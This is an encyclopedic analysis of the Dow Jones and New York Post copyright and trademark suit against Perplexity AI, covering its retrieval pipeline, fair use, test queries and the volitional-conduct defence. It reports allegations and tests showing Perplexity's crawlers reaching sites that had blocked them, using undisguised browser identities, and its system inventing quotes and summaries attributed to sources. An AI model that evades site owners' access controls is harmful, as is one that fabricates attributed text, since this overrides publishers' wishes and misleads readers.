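# Dow Jones and New York Post v. Perplexity AI

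## The companies, the product and the three claims

*Dow Jones & Company v. Perplexity AI* is a copyright and trademark lawsuit in the federal district court for the Southern District of New York. Two newspaper publishers, Dow Jones & Company and NYP Holdings, filed it on 21 October 2024 as case No. 24-cv-7984. The defendant, Perplexity AI, is a San Francisco company whose product answers questions in a few paragraphs based on web pages. Judge Katherine Polk Failla presides. The publishers' *Complaint* (2024) opens by accusing Perplexity of "a massive amount of illegal copying of publishers' copyrighted works" and of a scheme to "compete for readers while simultaneously freeriding" on journalism that the publishers pay for.

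The legal wrong at issue is copying, and the publishers sued over it because Perplexity competes with them for readers. Someone who gets the substance of an article from Perplexity has less reason to open the article, and the publishers earn most of their money when people open articles or subscribe to read them.

Both plaintiffs belong to News Corp, Rupert Murdoch's media group. Dow Jones has published The Wall Street Journal since 1889 and also owns Barron's and MarketWatch. NYP Holdings is the parent of the New York Post, which Alexander Hamilton first published in 1801. They earn money from original reporting mainly through digital subscriptions and online advertising. They also sell licences, recently to AI companies as well. News Corp signed such a deal with OpenAI a few months before the suit.

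Perplexity launched in 2022 and employs no journalists. It calls its product an "answer engine" and offers a free version and a $20-a-month subscription, Perplexity Pro. Language models from several developers, including OpenAI and Meta, write its answers, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2024). Perplexity's website listed "Skip the Links" as the first reason under the heading "Why Choose Perplexity?", and the publishers repeatedly cite that slogan as proof that Perplexity means its answers to replace a visit to the source.

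Perplexity has grown a great deal during the case. When the suit began in 2024, it had raised more than $150 million, had a reported valuation above $3 billion and handled about 250 million queries a month, according to figures the publishers gathered from the press and Perplexity's own posts. Its valuation was $18 billion in August 2025, according to *Perplexity, the $18 billion AI 'answer machine,' wants to play nice* (Nolan, 2025). As of February 2026 its latest valuation was $20 billion, according to Briefly's *Perplexity's legal battle with news publishers intensifies*. The publishers treat the 2024 valuation as a sign of how much revenue has moved from newspapers to Perplexity, but it is a weak sign, because a valuation reflects what investors expect a company to earn and is little guide to whose readers it took.

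### How the answer engine works

An ordinary search engine also copies web pages into an index, a stored collection it can search quickly, and then shows the user a list of links. Publishers have historically tolerated that copying because the links send them readers. An answer engine writes the reply itself, using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to write from.

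Dow Jones and NYP Holdings describe the process in enough detail to identify where they think Perplexity makes a copy. They plead much of this "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for what a party believes but cannot yet show from its own knowledge. They allege the following steps.

1. Crawlers, which are programs that visit web pages automatically, fetch the articles. They may take them from the publishers' own sites or from the sites of companies that license the articles, and some of the crawlers may belong to third parties working under Perplexity's direction. The publishers count this as copying whichever route Perplexity uses. They add that Perplexity has sometimes ignored robots.txt, the file in which a website tells crawlers what they may not fetch.

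2. Perplexity stores the text in its index (the publishers' "RAG index"), which it arranges for fast retrieval and updates continuously. This is the central alleged copy. The publishers believe that the index has taken in hundreds of thousands of their articles. They speak of a single index for simplicity and allow that Perplexity may store the material in other ways too.

3. When a user asks a question, the system looks for relevant documents and picks out relevant paragraphs. Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, described the principle on a podcast in June 2024: "you're not supposed to say anything that you don't retrieve". The publishers name no separate copy at this step, though they say that they do not know how many the system makes along the way.

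4. The system places the selected text, together with the user's question, in the model's context window, meaning the text that a language model has in front of it as it writes. The publishers count this as another copy.

5. The model generates the answer, predicting one stretch of words after another, and the user sees it with citations that link to the sources. The answer may repeat an article word for word, paraphrase it, or mix the two. In each case the publishers call it an infringing copy or an infringing derivative of the original.

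6. Perplexity keeps the answer in a further database, which it uses for analysis and other purposes. Where the answer contains the publishers' text, they allege one more copy.

The fourth, fifth and sixth steps happen again with every question, so a popular article that Perplexity fetched only once could lead to a very large number of alleged copies.

Perplexity's public descriptions support the outline. Its website has told users that it "scours the internet" for articles, websites and journals and compiles what it finds into an easily understood answer. That description doesn't specify how much of any one article the index holds, or for how long. The publishers concede that they could hardly find out all the ways Perplexity uses their work without a court order for its records. The court has made no findings on the point either. Failla (2025) described the same sequence in *Opinion and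 Order*, from index to language model to answer, but she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, when a judge takes the plaintiff's well-pleaded allegations as true.

Retrieval differs from training, which is the subject of many other copyright suits against AI companies. To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of text through it and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts words well. The model can then write without looking anything up, and it is often hard to tell which texts contributed to a given sentence. In retrieval, the article itself is in the model's context window as it writes, and the answer usually cites it. An index can also hold a story from this morning, while a model's training may have ended months ago. Retrieval therefore competes more directly with newspapers, whose stories lose much of their value within a day or two. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Generative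 AI Meets Generative Litigation* identifies the RAG index as the feature that separates this suit from certain others pending against AI companies. The publishers do not accuse Perplexity of training a model on their work in any of the three counts.

### The three counts

The first count concerns inputs, the copies Perplexity makes to build its index. The second concerns outputs, the answers it shows to users and the copies made while producing and storing them. The third is a trademark claim about answers that credit the newspapers with things they never printed. The publishers have amended their complaint twice since October 2024 and have kept all three claims. The operative version, the Second Amended Complaint of January 2025, is ten pages longer, as the litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World noted in *Dow Jones files Second Amended Complaint v. Perplexity AI* (2025). According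 to a reader's comment there, the main additions concern why the case belongs in New York.

Copyright gives the owner of an original work the exclusive right to reproduce it and to make new works based on it. The right covers expression, which in a news article is mainly the wording and the writer's choice and arrangement of material. Anyone may use the facts, however much a newspaper spent finding them. A rival paper may therefore report the Journal's scoop the same afternoon if it uses its own words.

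That distinction affects the first two counts differently. On the first, if Perplexity stored whole articles in its index, it copied the prose along with the facts, and the publishers argue that this was infringement even if no user ever saw the text. The second count is harder for them because it covers summaries and abridgements as well as verbatim text, and a summary in fresh words may copy little besides facts. When CNN brought a similar suit, Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer said, "You can't copyright facts", according to Bloomberg Government's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI*. *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts*, from the legal news service Law360, reports that specialists see the same difficulty for news organisations that sue over AI training. These organisations need to show either that chatbots use their prose and not merely their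 facts, or that the practice dilutes the market for human journalism.

Even where Perplexity did copy protected prose, it can plead fair use, the American defence that permits some copying without a licence. Congress listed four factors in section 107 of the Copyright Act, and judges weigh them together:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", that is, whether it adds something new with a further purpose or a different character;
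- the nature of the copyrighted work;
- how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
- the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value.

Dow Jones and NYP Holdings argued against a fair use defence before Perplexity had raised one in court. They say that Perplexity's use is purely commercial, that it copies every word it can get, and that its answers replace the articles and so reduce subscriptions, advertising and licence sales to other AI companies. They also deny that the answer engine adds any expression or message of its own. They do not address the second fair use factor, on which newspapers have a weaker case because courts protect factual writing less strongly than fiction. Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, had told The Verge in July 2024 that the company felt "clearly within those bounds" of fair use. Perplexity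 must prove the defence, which could succeed for the index and fail for some of the answers, or the other way round.

The third count rests on trademark law, which protects names and signs that identify where a product comes from. The publishers allege both false designation of origin and dilution. False designation of origin means using a name in a way that is likely to confuse people about who made, sponsored or approved something. Dilution means using a famous name in a way that makes it less distinctive (blurring) or damages its reputation (tarnishment), even if nobody is confused. The publishers say Perplexity does all of this when its system invents text and attributes it to The Wall Street Journal or the New York Post. AI developers call such inventions hallucinations.

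Copyright could not cover those answers, because making up sentences that are not in an article does not infringe it. The third count therefore covers answers that are not faithful enough to the publishers' journalism, whereas the second covers answers that are too faithful. The two claims are consistent because a product can do both on different occasions, but evidence for one will rarely help with the other. Perplexity has suggested that merely citing a newspaper does not lead consumers to think the newspaper is affiliated with Perplexity. Bloomberg Government's *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* reports that argument in connection with The New York Times, which has sued Perplexity separately.

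### The July letter and Perplexity's reply

The two sides disagree about how their contact before the suit ended. In July 2024 the publishers sent Perplexity a letter that set out their legal objections and offered to discuss a licence. They said in the original complaint that Perplexity "did not bother to respond".

The publishers had to revise their allegation that Perplexity had not answered their letter. On 24 October 2024, three days after the filing, Perplexity said in a blog post that it had replied the same day and that "instead of continuing the dialogue, they filed this lawsuit" (Babu, 2024, *Perplexity says will defend itself in the Dow Jones, New York Post*). The publishers filed an amended complaint on 11 December, apparently to correct the allegation, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. ArentFox Schiff's summary says the new version acknowledges that Perplexity seemingly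 did respond and offered to share information about its revenue-sharing model, which the publishers consider inadequate. A reader who commented on the second amendment adds that the publishers say they never received the email. The remaining, narrow disagreement is over whether the reply arrived and whether offering information about an existing programme was a real answer to an offer of licence talks. Either way, Perplexity had notice of the publishers' objections from July 2024, which matters because they accuse it of copying wilfully.

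Srinivas first responded in public at the WSJ Tech Live conference, two days after the suit. According to MediaPost's *Perplexity CEO 'Surprised' By Dow Jones Lawsuit*, he said that the lawsuit had surprised him, that the publisher had approached Perplexity in June, and that Perplexity had been willing to talk.

Perplexity made a broader defence in the blog post of the following day, which McKay's *Perplexity Fires Back at News Corp Lawsuit, Calling Claims "Misleading"* covers most fully. The company called the claims "misleading at best" and maintained that its practices fit long-established legal norms. It pointed out that it displays its sources above each answer and cites them again within the text. It said that it already shared revenue with Time, Fortune and Der Spiegel, and that it would welcome the two newspapers if they chose "to work with us in good faith". It called the sample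 answers in the complaint "disingenuous", saying that News Corp had misrepresented both those outputs and the purpose of the platform. It said of publishers who sue AI companies in general that "they wish this technology didn't exist". It described the lawsuit as shortsighted and self-defeating, and argued that publishers and AI companies could build businesses together that would enlarge the market for both.

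Citing a source answers a charge of plagiarism, but copyright law has no rule that credit excuses copying, as the publishers had already said in their complaint. The links may still help Perplexity on the question of whether people who read an answer go on to open the article. The revenue-sharing deals show that some publishers found Perplexity's terms acceptable, but Dow Jones and NYP Holdings see the programme as an attempt to dictate the price of a licence after taking their work. The objection to the sample answers is potentially the most serious because it concerns the publishers' evidence, and Perplexity has since developed it in court.

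News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, accused Perplexity of presenting "repurposed material as a direct substitute for the original source". He praised OpenAI by contrast and said News Corp "would rather woo than sue".

### Stages of the case

Other news organisations, including The New York Times, the Chicago Tribune and CNN, have also sued Perplexity. Judge Failla declined to treat the Times and Tribune cases as related to hers, so two other judges in the same court are handling them, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. The judges may therefore reach different conclusions on similar facts.

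In the Dow Jones case itself, press reports show no ruling yet on whether Perplexity infringed or on fair use. Since the autumn of 2025 the parties have mostly argued about discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must disclose relevant records and witnesses. The main dates are these:

- July 2024: The publishers wrote to Perplexity and offered licence talks.
- 21 October 2024: They filed the original complaint.
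- 24 October 2024: Perplexity published its reply.
- 11 December 2024: The publishers filed the First Amended Complaint, with the corrected account of the letter.
- 28 January 2025: They filed the Second Amended Complaint, which is the operative one.
- 18 February 2025: Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the case or move it to California.
- 21 August 2025: Failla denied that motion in full.
- August to November 2025: Perplexity filed its answer to the operative complaint and changed its lawyers, and the parties began to dispute access to its source code.
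- February 2026: Failla extended the timetable. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Polk Failla extends discovery to Oct. 19, 2026 in Dow Jones* (2026) gives the new dates as 20 July for the end of fact discovery, 15 September for a pretrial conference and 19 October for the end of expert discovery.
- 24 February 2026: Perplexity asked for records of the test queries that the publishers had run before suing, and accused them of "entrapment", as Tobitt (2026) reported in *Perplexity claims News Corp tried to 'entrap' chatbot to make copyright case*.
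- 20 March 2026: Failla refused the publishers' request for documents on how Perplexity measures and optimises its product's performance, according to Law360's *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc*.
- April 2026: Perplexity lost a dispute over its user-activity logs, the records of what users asked and what the system did in reply. It must hand over seven more months of them, as Moreno (2026) reported in *Dow Jones Wins Order For More Months Of Perplexity AI Logs*.
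- July 2026: Failla gave the publishers access to the personal email of two Perplexity founders, Denis Yarats and Johnny Ho, according to MLex's *Dow Jones, NYP Holdings win access to Perplexity AI founders' personal emails* (2026). This is the latest order in press reports.

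## The publishers' test queries and who caused the copies

Before they sued, Dow Jones and NYP Holdings put questions to Perplexity and kept the answers. They reproduced four in their complaint and attached the original articles for comparison. The four answers concern only three articles, all from the summer of 2024.

1. A user of Perplexity Pro, the paid version, asked what the New York Post's lead sports columnist had recently said about the New York Mets. Perplexity described several pieces. The user then asked for the full text of one of them, which had run on page 74 of the 23 June print edition, and Perplexity returned the whole column word for word.

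2. Perplexity's free version produced a detailed summary of a Wall Street Journal article that sat behind the paper's paywall. The article had started on the front page of the 31 July edition.

3. A Pro user asked for the full text of a Post article from 17 August. The first 139 words of the answer matched the article exactly. Perplexity's system made up the next five paragraphs, which contained information that was not in the article.

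4. After the summary of the Journal article, a user asked for key quotes from it, apparently in the free version again. Perplexity offered "several key quotes". Only one phrase in them, "limited inventory and production capability", came from the article.

The publishers offer the Mets column and the Journal summary as evidence of copying, and the false quotes as evidence for their trademark claim. They use the answer about the August article for both purposes.

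### What four answers can prove

The Mets answer is the strongest of the four. It shows that in 2024 a paying customer could get a complete, recent newspaper column from Perplexity with two questions. It also gives some support to the claim about the index. A language model can repeat a whole column exactly only if the text is in its input or it memorised the text in training, and it is unlikely to have memorised one sports column that was at most a few months old. Perplexity's system had therefore probably retrieved the full text, either from its index or by fetching a web page at that moment, but the answer doesn't show which.

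The other Post answer suggests that Perplexity's collection was less complete. The answer copies 139 words and then starts inventing text, so the system may have had only the opening of the article. The false quotes from the Journal also suggest missing text, because a model with the full article in its context window should have little trouble quoting it. It may have had only an excerpt, or other outlets' reports of the same story. These are guesses from a handful of screenshots, and Perplexity's records of what it had stored would be much better evidence.

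The publishers' examples show how much copied text an answer can contain, but not how often ordinary users receive it. The publishers chose the four answers because they looked bad for Perplexity, as plaintiffs usually do. They say they believe there are many more such answers, and that with Pro they have obtained anything from three paragraphs to an entire Post article verbatim.

One unlicensed copy of a whole article can be enough to establish that the Mets answer infringed, but how often Perplexity made such copies matters for the harm. A copy that only a newspaper's lawyer asks for takes no readers from the newspaper. At 250 million queries a month, though, one reproduced article in every million answers would have made 250 a month. Perplexity's user-activity logs could supply the real rate, since they cover millions of queries, according to Minerva26's *The AI Company Is the Evidence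 Now* (2026).

### The "entrapment" dispute

In February 2026, Perplexity requested the publishers' test records to find out how many attempts the four answers had taken. The publishers had disclosed a small number of queries, Tobitt reported. Perplexity had then searched its own database and found hundreds more that it attributed to them by "their timing and substance". The company said the publishers had been looking for a basis to sue and had "crossed the line from investigation to entrapment".

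Perplexity gave the judge a sample exchange. The tester first asked about reports that Meta was running ads that led people to sellers of illegal drugs, and got a summary with four sources. The tester then pasted in a link to the Journal's article and got a summary of it. When the tester asked for the article's first paragraph, the system gave a paraphrase. When told to retype the first two paragraphs word for word, it refused and offered to summarise them. Perplexity described this as its "anti-infringement guardrails" working. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, wrote on LinkedIn that Dow Jones had at one point pressed "retry" more than 50 times after Perplexity refused to copy.

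Entrapment is a criminal defence for people whom the police induce to commit a crime they weren't otherwise inclined to commit. It doesn't apply to a copyright suit between companies, and rights owners often investigate by posing as customers. Perplexity's complaint still has some force as a point about evidence, because if the publishers needed hundreds of tries to get a few copies, a reader with no reason to press "retry" 50 times would seldom see one.

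But Perplexity selected its example too, and it picked a conversation in which its guardrails worked. They did not prevent the copying of the Mets column, which the publishers say took two plain requests and no trick to get around a refusal. Nobody outside the case knows how many similar conversations failed to produce a copy first.

The publishers answered that most of their queries were "work product", meaning material that a party prepares in anticipation of a lawsuit, which the other side usually cannot demand. Perplexity replied that the publishers gave up this protection whenever they pressed "enter", because they were sending the material to the company they intended to sue. Showing work product to an opponent ordinarily ends the protection, so this is a good argument about the wording of the queries. But Perplexity already has the wording in its logs. It lacks confirmation of which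 queries came from the publishers, and a complete list might reveal more about how their lawyers planned the investigation than any single query does.

Press coverage and published case listings show no ruling on the request. The 20 March order listed by Law360 dealt only with the publishers' own request for documents. The number of attempts therefore comes from Perplexity's own estimate of "hundreds".

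### The Cartoon Network decision

Perplexity also argues in its defence that when a publisher's own request produces a copy, the person who typed the request made the copy, not Perplexity. The company has developed this defence most fully in later suits by other publishers. The same argument would apply to copies requested by ordinary users.

The defence rests on a requirement called volitional conduct. A direct infringer must have caused the copy by its own act, and owning a machine that someone else uses to make copies is not enough. Despite the name, the requirement has nothing to do with intending to break the law. Direct infringement is a strict liability wrong, so a company that makes an unlicensed copy by accident is still liable unless it has a defence such as fair use.

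The leading decision in New York is *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings*, which the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit decided in 2008. CSC Holdings, the cable company Cablevision, planned a remote video recorder. A customer at home would choose a programme, and Cablevision's machines would record it and store it at the company's premises for that customer to watch later. Owners of television programmes sued. Like Dow Jones and NYP Holdings, they alleged only direct infringement and did not argue that the company was liable for its customers' copying.

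The appeals court held that the customers made the recordings. Cablevision's system produced them automatically on a customer's command, so the company was much like a shop that lets people use its photocopier. Cablevision had "unfettered discretion" over which programming to make available for recording, but the judges thought that choice too remote from the copying to make the company the copier.

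The decision had limits that matter for Perplexity. The judges noted that Cablevision chose the channels but not the programmes they showed. They contrasted this with video on demand, where a cable company picks the individual programmes and makes them available in advance. They also left open the possibility that a company could contribute so much to making a copy that it would be directly liable even though someone else pressed the button.

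In a later case, *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes* (2016), the Second Circuit did find volitional conduct where an online music service had retrieved copyrighted material without a specific request from the user. Perplexity relies on this distinction to argue that a service that copies automatically at a user's request is not a direct infringer, while one that copies without a request can be.

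### The suits by The New York Times, the Chicago Tribune and CNN

Perplexity used the defence in November 2025 against Encyclopaedia Britannica and its dictionary publisher, Merriam-Webster. According to MLex's *Perplexity urges dismissal of Britannica, Webster's 'output' infringement claim* (2025), Perplexity said their claim about outputs depended on "atypical usage", namely explicit requests for verbatim copies, probably entered by the plaintiffs themselves.

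The Chicago Tribune and The New York Times sued the following month, within a day of each other, as Axios' *Chicago Tribune sues Perplexity AI for copyright infringement* (2025) reported. Both newspapers complain about inputs, outputs and misuse of their trademarks, as Dow Jones and NYP Holdings do. They also claim, in the alternative, that Perplexity is secondarily liable for infringement by its users. The suits began before different judges, but Judge Loretta Preska now has both.

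On 27 February 2026, three days after the "entrapment" letter in the Dow Jones case, Perplexity asked Preska to dismiss the claims about outputs. It made its argument in the *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026). The newspapers amended their complaints on 20 March, and Perplexity filed a revised version of the motion on 17 April.

Perplexity mainly argues that nobody at the company acts between a user's question and the answer. It says the user sets the system running, as the user did with Cablevision's recorder. Perplexity calls the newspapers' prompts "highly atypical, litigation-driven" behaviour and lists them at length. One asked for an article's first five paragraphs, another for "exact passages". Several told the system "to provide the contents" of a specified article.

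These prompts are more direct than the ones in the Dow Jones complaint. The newspapers tied eleven examples to a registered copyright, and ten of them came from requests for the contents of a specific article. The testers sent those ten requests through the Sonar API, which software developers use to build Perplexity's answers into their own products. The examples are good evidence of what the system can retrieve and reproduce, but weaker evidence of what someone reading the news on Perplexity's website would see.

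Perplexity also says the newspapers have given no facts about most of the works they are suing over. In February it counted 3,240 copyright registrations in the Tribune's complaint and found supporting facts for six. That figure covers only the Tribune, and one registration can cover many articles, although Bloomberg Government reported it as the number of works in the suit. For the Times, Perplexity counted five works with supporting facts out of "millions", which together with the Tribune's six make up the eleven examples. The amended complaints describe answers based on nine other articles, but Perplexity says the newspapers identified no registration for them, and an American publisher must normally register a work before suing over it.

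The newspapers reply that the examples support a reasonable inference that Perplexity is producing "massive amounts" of similar answers from nearly all their work. Perplexity objects that the newspapers' lawyers got fewer than a dozen "after an undisclosed number of attempts". The same dispute arises in the Dow Jones case. Because lawyers picked the examples, nobody can use them to work out how often Perplexity copies. They do make it plausible that other users have received copies, and plausibility is the standard at this stage of a lawsuit. Preska must decide whether the newspapers have to show this plausibility for each work. If they do, the claims about outputs could shrink to the few articles that the newspapers have tested. The same rule would also be a problem for Dow Jones and NYP Holdings, whose four answers cover three articles out of the hundreds of thousands that they believe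 Perplexity copied.

If users make the copies, the newspapers can still try their alternative claim, that Perplexity is secondarily liable. That claim became harder to prove in March 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a case about an internet provider whose customers pirated music. The court held that a company is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can show this by proving that the company encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Continuing to provide a service while knowing that users infringe is no longer enough. The newspapers' test queries pose another problem, because secondary liability requires that somebody else infringed, and a newspaper doesn't infringe its own copyright by asking for its own article. Perplexity points out that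 the newspapers identify no outside users who have obtained copies this way.

Dow Jones and NYP Holdings bring three counts, none of which is a separate count for secondary liability. If the volitional conduct defence succeeded against them, they would have no alternative basis for their claim over outputs unless they amended the complaint again.

In a joint reply filed in May, the Times and the Tribune wrote that "Perplexity itself scraped, crawled, copied, and curated Plaintiffs' content for use in generating outputs", according to MLex's *Chicago Tribune, New York Times defend copyright claims against Perplexity AI* (2026). They also cited the "skip the links" slogan as encouragement to infringe, which is the kind of evidence *Cox* calls for. The slogan may not be enough, because a user can skip a link by reading a lawful summary of the facts. Britannica and Merriam-Webster had already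 objected that Perplexity was artificially separating the copying of inputs from the generation of outputs, according to MLex's *Britannica, Webster defend US copyright claims against Perplexity* (2025).

The newspapers' lawyer, Steven Lieberman, went further in public and overstated Perplexity's position, saying that it "does not dispute" copying the Times's journalism from behind a paywall. Perplexity left the claims about inputs out of its motion, but it wrote in the same document that it disputes them.

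CNN sued Perplexity on 28 May 2026, through the same law firm, over more than 17,000 stories, videos, images and other items. CNN (2026) alleges that Perplexity takes as much content as it can from CNN and other trusted sources so that its users can avoid "extra steps and clicks". Knobbe Martens' *How CNN's Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against Perplexity AI* reports that the two companies had earlier negotiated terms for a licence, and that Perplexity had announced CNN as a launch partner for its Comet Plus service before the talks failed. Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* reports that Perplexity asked the court in August to cut the case down substantially, again saying that it isn't liable for automated responses to users' prompts.

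Press reports show no ruling on the defence in any of these suits. In its favour, Perplexity can cite a 2019 decision by Preska herself, who dismissed a copyright claim against the online marketplace Bonanza.com because the plaintiff had not alleged volitional conduct. The publishers can point to a November 2025 decision in the same court that let news organisations pursue their claims over the outputs of Cohere, another AI company (Loeb & Loeb, *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc*, 2025). Perplexity discusses that decision in connection with secondary liability and trademarks, not as an authority on who makes the copy.

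The intellectual property lawyer Nate Garhart thinks the defence will probably fail at this early stage and that its later prospects are uncertain. He argues in *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield* (2026) that a Cablevision customer recorded one identified programme, whereas Perplexity built a system to collect, index and reproduce text on a large scale. The more deliberately a copying system is designed, the harder it is to say that the user alone made the copy. Garhart expects Perplexity to answer that it runs a general-purpose tool, makes no editorial choice when a user asks a question and does not want to reproduce articles verbatim. The last point would not help much, because the rule never required an intent to infringe.

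### Applying the defence to the Mets column

The Mets exchange is a useful test because both the user and Perplexity contributed to the result. The user named the newspaper, its lead sports columnist and the team, then picked one of the columns Perplexity had described and asked for the full text. Under Perplexity's theory, that final request was equivalent to pressing "record".

If the publishers are right about the index, Perplexity had stored the column before the Mets user asked for anything. Perplexity also chose which pieces to offer when the user had not named one, and its system delivered the text. Storage and selection alone would not show that Perplexity caused the copy, because Cablevision also kept recordings on its own machines and chose which channels to carry. But a Cablevision customer's recording did not exist until the customer asked for it. On the publishers' account, the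 Mets user received a new copy of something Perplexity had already copied for its own purposes, which looks more like video on demand than a video recorder.

The opening question also causes trouble for Perplexity, because the user asked what a columnist had been saying and the system found the articles. If it had reproduced the whole column at that point, the case would have resembled *MP3tunes*, where the service fetched material that nobody had specifically requested. Perplexity's best fact is that the system gave only descriptions at first, and the full text came after the user had chosen a particular article.

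Perplexity's own account of its guardrails may hurt its case most. Unlike a video recorder, which copies whatever the customer selects, Perplexity's system can decline a request, and the company told Judge Failla that it did so when a tester asked for two paragraphs of the Journal's report on Meta. Whether a copy appears therefore depends on rules that Perplexity wrote as well as on the user's command, and in the Mets exchange those rules did not block the column. Perplexity could reply that the guardrails are also automatic, and that failing to block a copy is different from making one. That is a respectable answer, and courts have often treated a failure to prevent infringement as a matter for secondary liability. Still, it is hard for Perplexity to credit its system with refusing improper requests in one case and say in another that it simply does what users tell it.

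The comparison with Cablevision seems strained for the Mets column, though a judge could accept it. It is more convincing for the requests to the Sonar API, where the tester identified the article from the start and asked for its contents. An explicit request is the surest way for the publishers to get a verbatim copy, but it makes the user look responsible for the copy. An ordinary question about the news leaves the choice of source to Perplexity, but it tends to produce a summary, which may not infringe. The most useful evidence for the publishers would be a real customer's ordinary question that produced long passages of an article.

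The defence does not apply to the copying of articles into the index, which happens without a user's command. Perplexity itself treats the claims about inputs as different because they concern its own alleged acts.

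## Outside tests of how Perplexity collects articles

The first count depends on copies that nobody outside Perplexity can see. In their original complaint, Dow Jones and NYP Holdings allege that Perplexity's own crawlers took articles from the newspapers' and licensees' websites, and that third-party crawlers under its "direction and control" may have collected more. They don't say how many articles each group of crawlers collected. They cite a single article, from The Verge in June 2024, for their allegation that Perplexity has sometimes evaded robots.txt.

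How Perplexity obtained an article makes little difference to whether a stored copy infringes, but it affects who can prove the copying. If Perplexity took a Journal article from a licensee's site, for example, the Journal's own server logs would not show the visit.

Journalists, an internet infrastructure company and Reddit have each tested how Perplexity gets its text. None has reported testing a page from the Journal or the Post.

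### Visits to sites that had blocked Perplexity

Robb Knight, a developer who works on the website MacStories, ran the first of these tests in June 2024. He used the site's robots.txt file to tell AI crawlers to stay away and set the server to refuse any that came anyway. He then published a post about what he had done and asked Perplexity to summarise it. He got "a perfect summary", with details he thought the system could not have guessed. His server logs pointed to an automated browser at an internet address that was not on Perplexity's public list.

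Mehrotra and Marchman (2024), in *Perplexity Is a Bullshit Machine*, followed up Knight's finding for WIRED. They created a new website, asked Perplexity to summarise it and watched the server log. Immediately after the request, a visitor arrived from the address Knight had found. Known Agents' *What is PerplexityBot?* warns that any bot can claim to be Perplexity's crawler, so a log entry by itself is poor proof of identity. The timing makes WIRED's evidence much stronger, because few people could have known that the site existed.

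Condé Nast, which owns WIRED, searched its logs and found at least 822 visits from the same address in three months. One of its engineers called that a "massive undercount", because the company keeps only a fraction of its logs. WIRED had disallowed Perplexity's crawler in robots.txt since earlier that year.

WIRED also found that Perplexity had summarized a page without reading it. The reporters put up a site containing only the sentence "I am a reporter with WIRED" and asked Perplexity for a summary. Their log recorded no visit, but Perplexity produced a story about a girl called Amelia who follows a trail of glowing mushrooms through a forest. Mehrotra and Marchman concluded that the system sometimes reconstructs an article from its web address and scraps of text in search engines. Even a roughly accurate summary of a Journal article is therefore weak evidence that Perplexity opened the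 article.

Srinivas replied that WIRED's questions showed "a deep and fundamental misunderstanding of how Perplexity and the Internet work". His statement did not dispute any specific finding, and he did not answer when WIRED asked whether he disputed the two analyses.

In August 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic between many websites and their visitors and sells tools for blocking bots, ran a test that ruled out reconstruction. Some customers had complained that Perplexity still had their content after they had blocked it. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) reports that the company's staff bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and nobody could find by browsing. They barred all automated visitors in robots.txt and added firewall rules against PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, the two crawlers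 that Perplexity publicly identifies as its own. When they then asked Perplexity about the domains, its answers described their contents in detail.

Since the text existed nowhere else, something must have fetched it from the test sites. Cloudflare says that when Perplexity's declared crawler was blocked, a second visitor arrived that identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac and used addresses outside Perplexity's published range. When Cloudflare blocked that visitor too, Perplexity's answers drew on other websites and lacked the earlier detail. When Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, ChatGPT's crawler stopped after reading the robots.txt file, and it also stopped when it met a block page instead.

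Cloudflare also attributed 3 to 6 million undeclared requests a day to Perplexity, across tens of thousands of domains, on top of 20 to 25 million declared ones. It said it had identified the undeclared traffic using machine learning and network signals, but it did not give enough detail for outsiders to check the count.

Dwyer, Perplexity's spokesperson, called the post a "sales pitch". He said that its screenshots "show that no content was accessed" and later that the bot was not Perplexity's, according to Dataconomy's *Cloudflare accuses Perplexity of evading anti bot rules* (2025). Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025), published in reply, said that Cloudflare had probably mistaken BrowserBase's traffic for Perplexity's. BrowserBase runs web browsers in the cloud for many customers. Perplexity admitted using it for "highly specialized tasks", but said it made fewer than 45,000 requests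 a day through the service, which would be at most 1.5% of the undeclared traffic.

Perplexity's reply is a serious answer to the claim about volume, and Cloudflare did have a product to sell, but the reply does little to explain the test results. A few visits to test domains would fit easily within 45,000 requests a day, and Perplexity has not explained how its answers could describe pages that only Cloudflare was supposed to know about. Cloudflare's result also agrees with what Knight and WIRED had found a year earlier.

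### Crawling for an index and fetching for a user

Perplexity's main defence is that Cloudflare confused two activities. A traditional crawler visits millions of pages in advance and stores them. What Perplexity calls a "user-driven agent" opens a page when a user asks a question that requires it, uses the text immediately and does not keep it. Perplexity points out that Google also lets fetches made on a user's behalf override robots.txt. On this view, Perplexity can promise to obey robots.txt when it crawls and still open a forbidden page to answer a user's question.

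The distinction limits what the tests prove about the first count. Knight, WIRED and Cloudflare each asked Perplexity about a particular site, and the visits they recorded could all have been fetches for a user. Their results show that Perplexity sometimes obtained a page against the owner's wishes, but not that it indexed the page or has ever stored an article from the Journal or the Post, let alone how many. A tester could check for storage by taking the page down after the first visit and asking about it again, but none of the three reported trying this.

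If Perplexity only fetched the newspapers' articles on request and then discarded them, the first count would be much weaker. The publishers could still object that each request put a copy in the model's context window, but Perplexity would argue that the user had caused it. Perplexity might also argue that the copy was too brief to count. In *Cartoon Network*, the court held that data held in Cablevision's buffer for no more than 1.2 seconds was not a copy in the legal sense. A language model may well need the text for longer.

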